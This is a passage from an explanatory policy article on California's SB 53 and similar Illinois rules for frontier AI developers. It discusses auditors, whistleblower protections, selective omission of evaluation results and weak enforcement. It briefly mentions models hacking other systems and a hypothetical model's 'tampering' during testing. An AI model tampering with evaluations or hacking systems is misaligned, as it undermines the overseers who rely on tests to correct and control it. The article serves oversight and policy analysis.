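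The accord's auditors could still be useful. Mascellino notes that the accord's language about models hacking other systems follows incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and an auditor who tests whether evaluation environments are isolated might prevent another incident. But such tests check safety controls, and the public could use the findings to check a company's disclosures only if it could see them.

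### Employees who know what is missing

The staff who ran an omitted evaluation are the people most likely to know about it. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a problem to the Attorney General, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate it. It also bars developers from using contracts to silence these employees. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Levi and colleagues describe similar rules in Illinois.

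An employee can reveal something a records search would miss, such as a manager's instruction not to rerun a test. One person with the right knowledge could also save an auditor months of searching.

However, California's rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees an alarming result may not qualify, and an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement is not an employee.

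To be protected, the employee must also reasonably believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Suppose a tester complains that the report on Model A doesn't mention the tampering on day 60. The omission was legal, and the later checkpoints passed the test, so the tester might have trouble meeting either condition. The protection is weakest for omissions that the law allows, which auditors are also least likely to report.

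### Making an omission count as a false statement

The laws' ban on materially false or misleading statements could cover some selective reporting. If four of the five virology tests had found the dangerous ability and the developer wrote "our testing found no dangerous virology ability", the statement would be false. If it wrote only that the model had passed the fifth test, a court would have to decide whether leaving out the other four made the statement misleading. The developer could argue that it had good technical reasons to prefer the fifth test, and rely on the exemption for good-faith statements.

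A developer could remove this ambiguity by adding a sentence to its report: "This is a complete list of the virology tests we ran on any version of Model A before day 130, including those we abandoned." If it had hidden four tests, that sentence would be false. An honest developer could make the statement at little risk if it kept good records. Regulators and customers could ask every developer for it, and they would learn something from a refusal. Given Anthropic's missing transcripts, a careful company would probably want to add "as far as we know", which is reasonable if it also describes how it searched for tests.

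The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's revenue threshold. If the state had a 5% chance of discovering a particular omission, the expected fine would be at most $50,000. Damage to the company's reputation would probably cost more, but that also depends on someone discovering the omission. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that without a robust requirement for outside verification, California may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

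### "Trust but verify" in California

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by Governor Newsom's expert working group, bases its advice on the principle of "trust but verify". It warns that transparency alone is not enough because companies can distort what the public understands.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (November 2026), examines how California should put that principle into practice. It explains that policymakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that will help them decide. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify what the companies claim.

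SB 53 currently relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they disclose. It does not expressly require anyone to audit a developer or even to review its internal-use summaries. The Attorney General could seek a company's records in an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect something.

Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and say that California will need stronger institutions for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. They also count the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. This choice may matter most for completeness, because the framework determines what a developer must summarise. If a framework named each test and required staff to log every version they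 ran, officials would have a list to check the report against.

Cotra considers talk of verification premature and points out that no company's public safety claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Outsiders could therefore verify every claim and still miss the main danger. Cotra recommends that they form their own hypotheses about what might go wrong and look for evidence, as scientists do. This is the only approach described here that could reveal that nobody had run a particular test, but it requires more access and expertise than checking a list.

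Few people have that expertise, and they move between the organisations involved. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. A fourth contributor works at Transluce, which is assessing OpenAI's tests. The report discloses all of this, and none of it shows that anyone's judgement was biased. But Illinois developers will recruit from the same small group when they look for auditors who understand frontier models and have no stake in the companies that build them.
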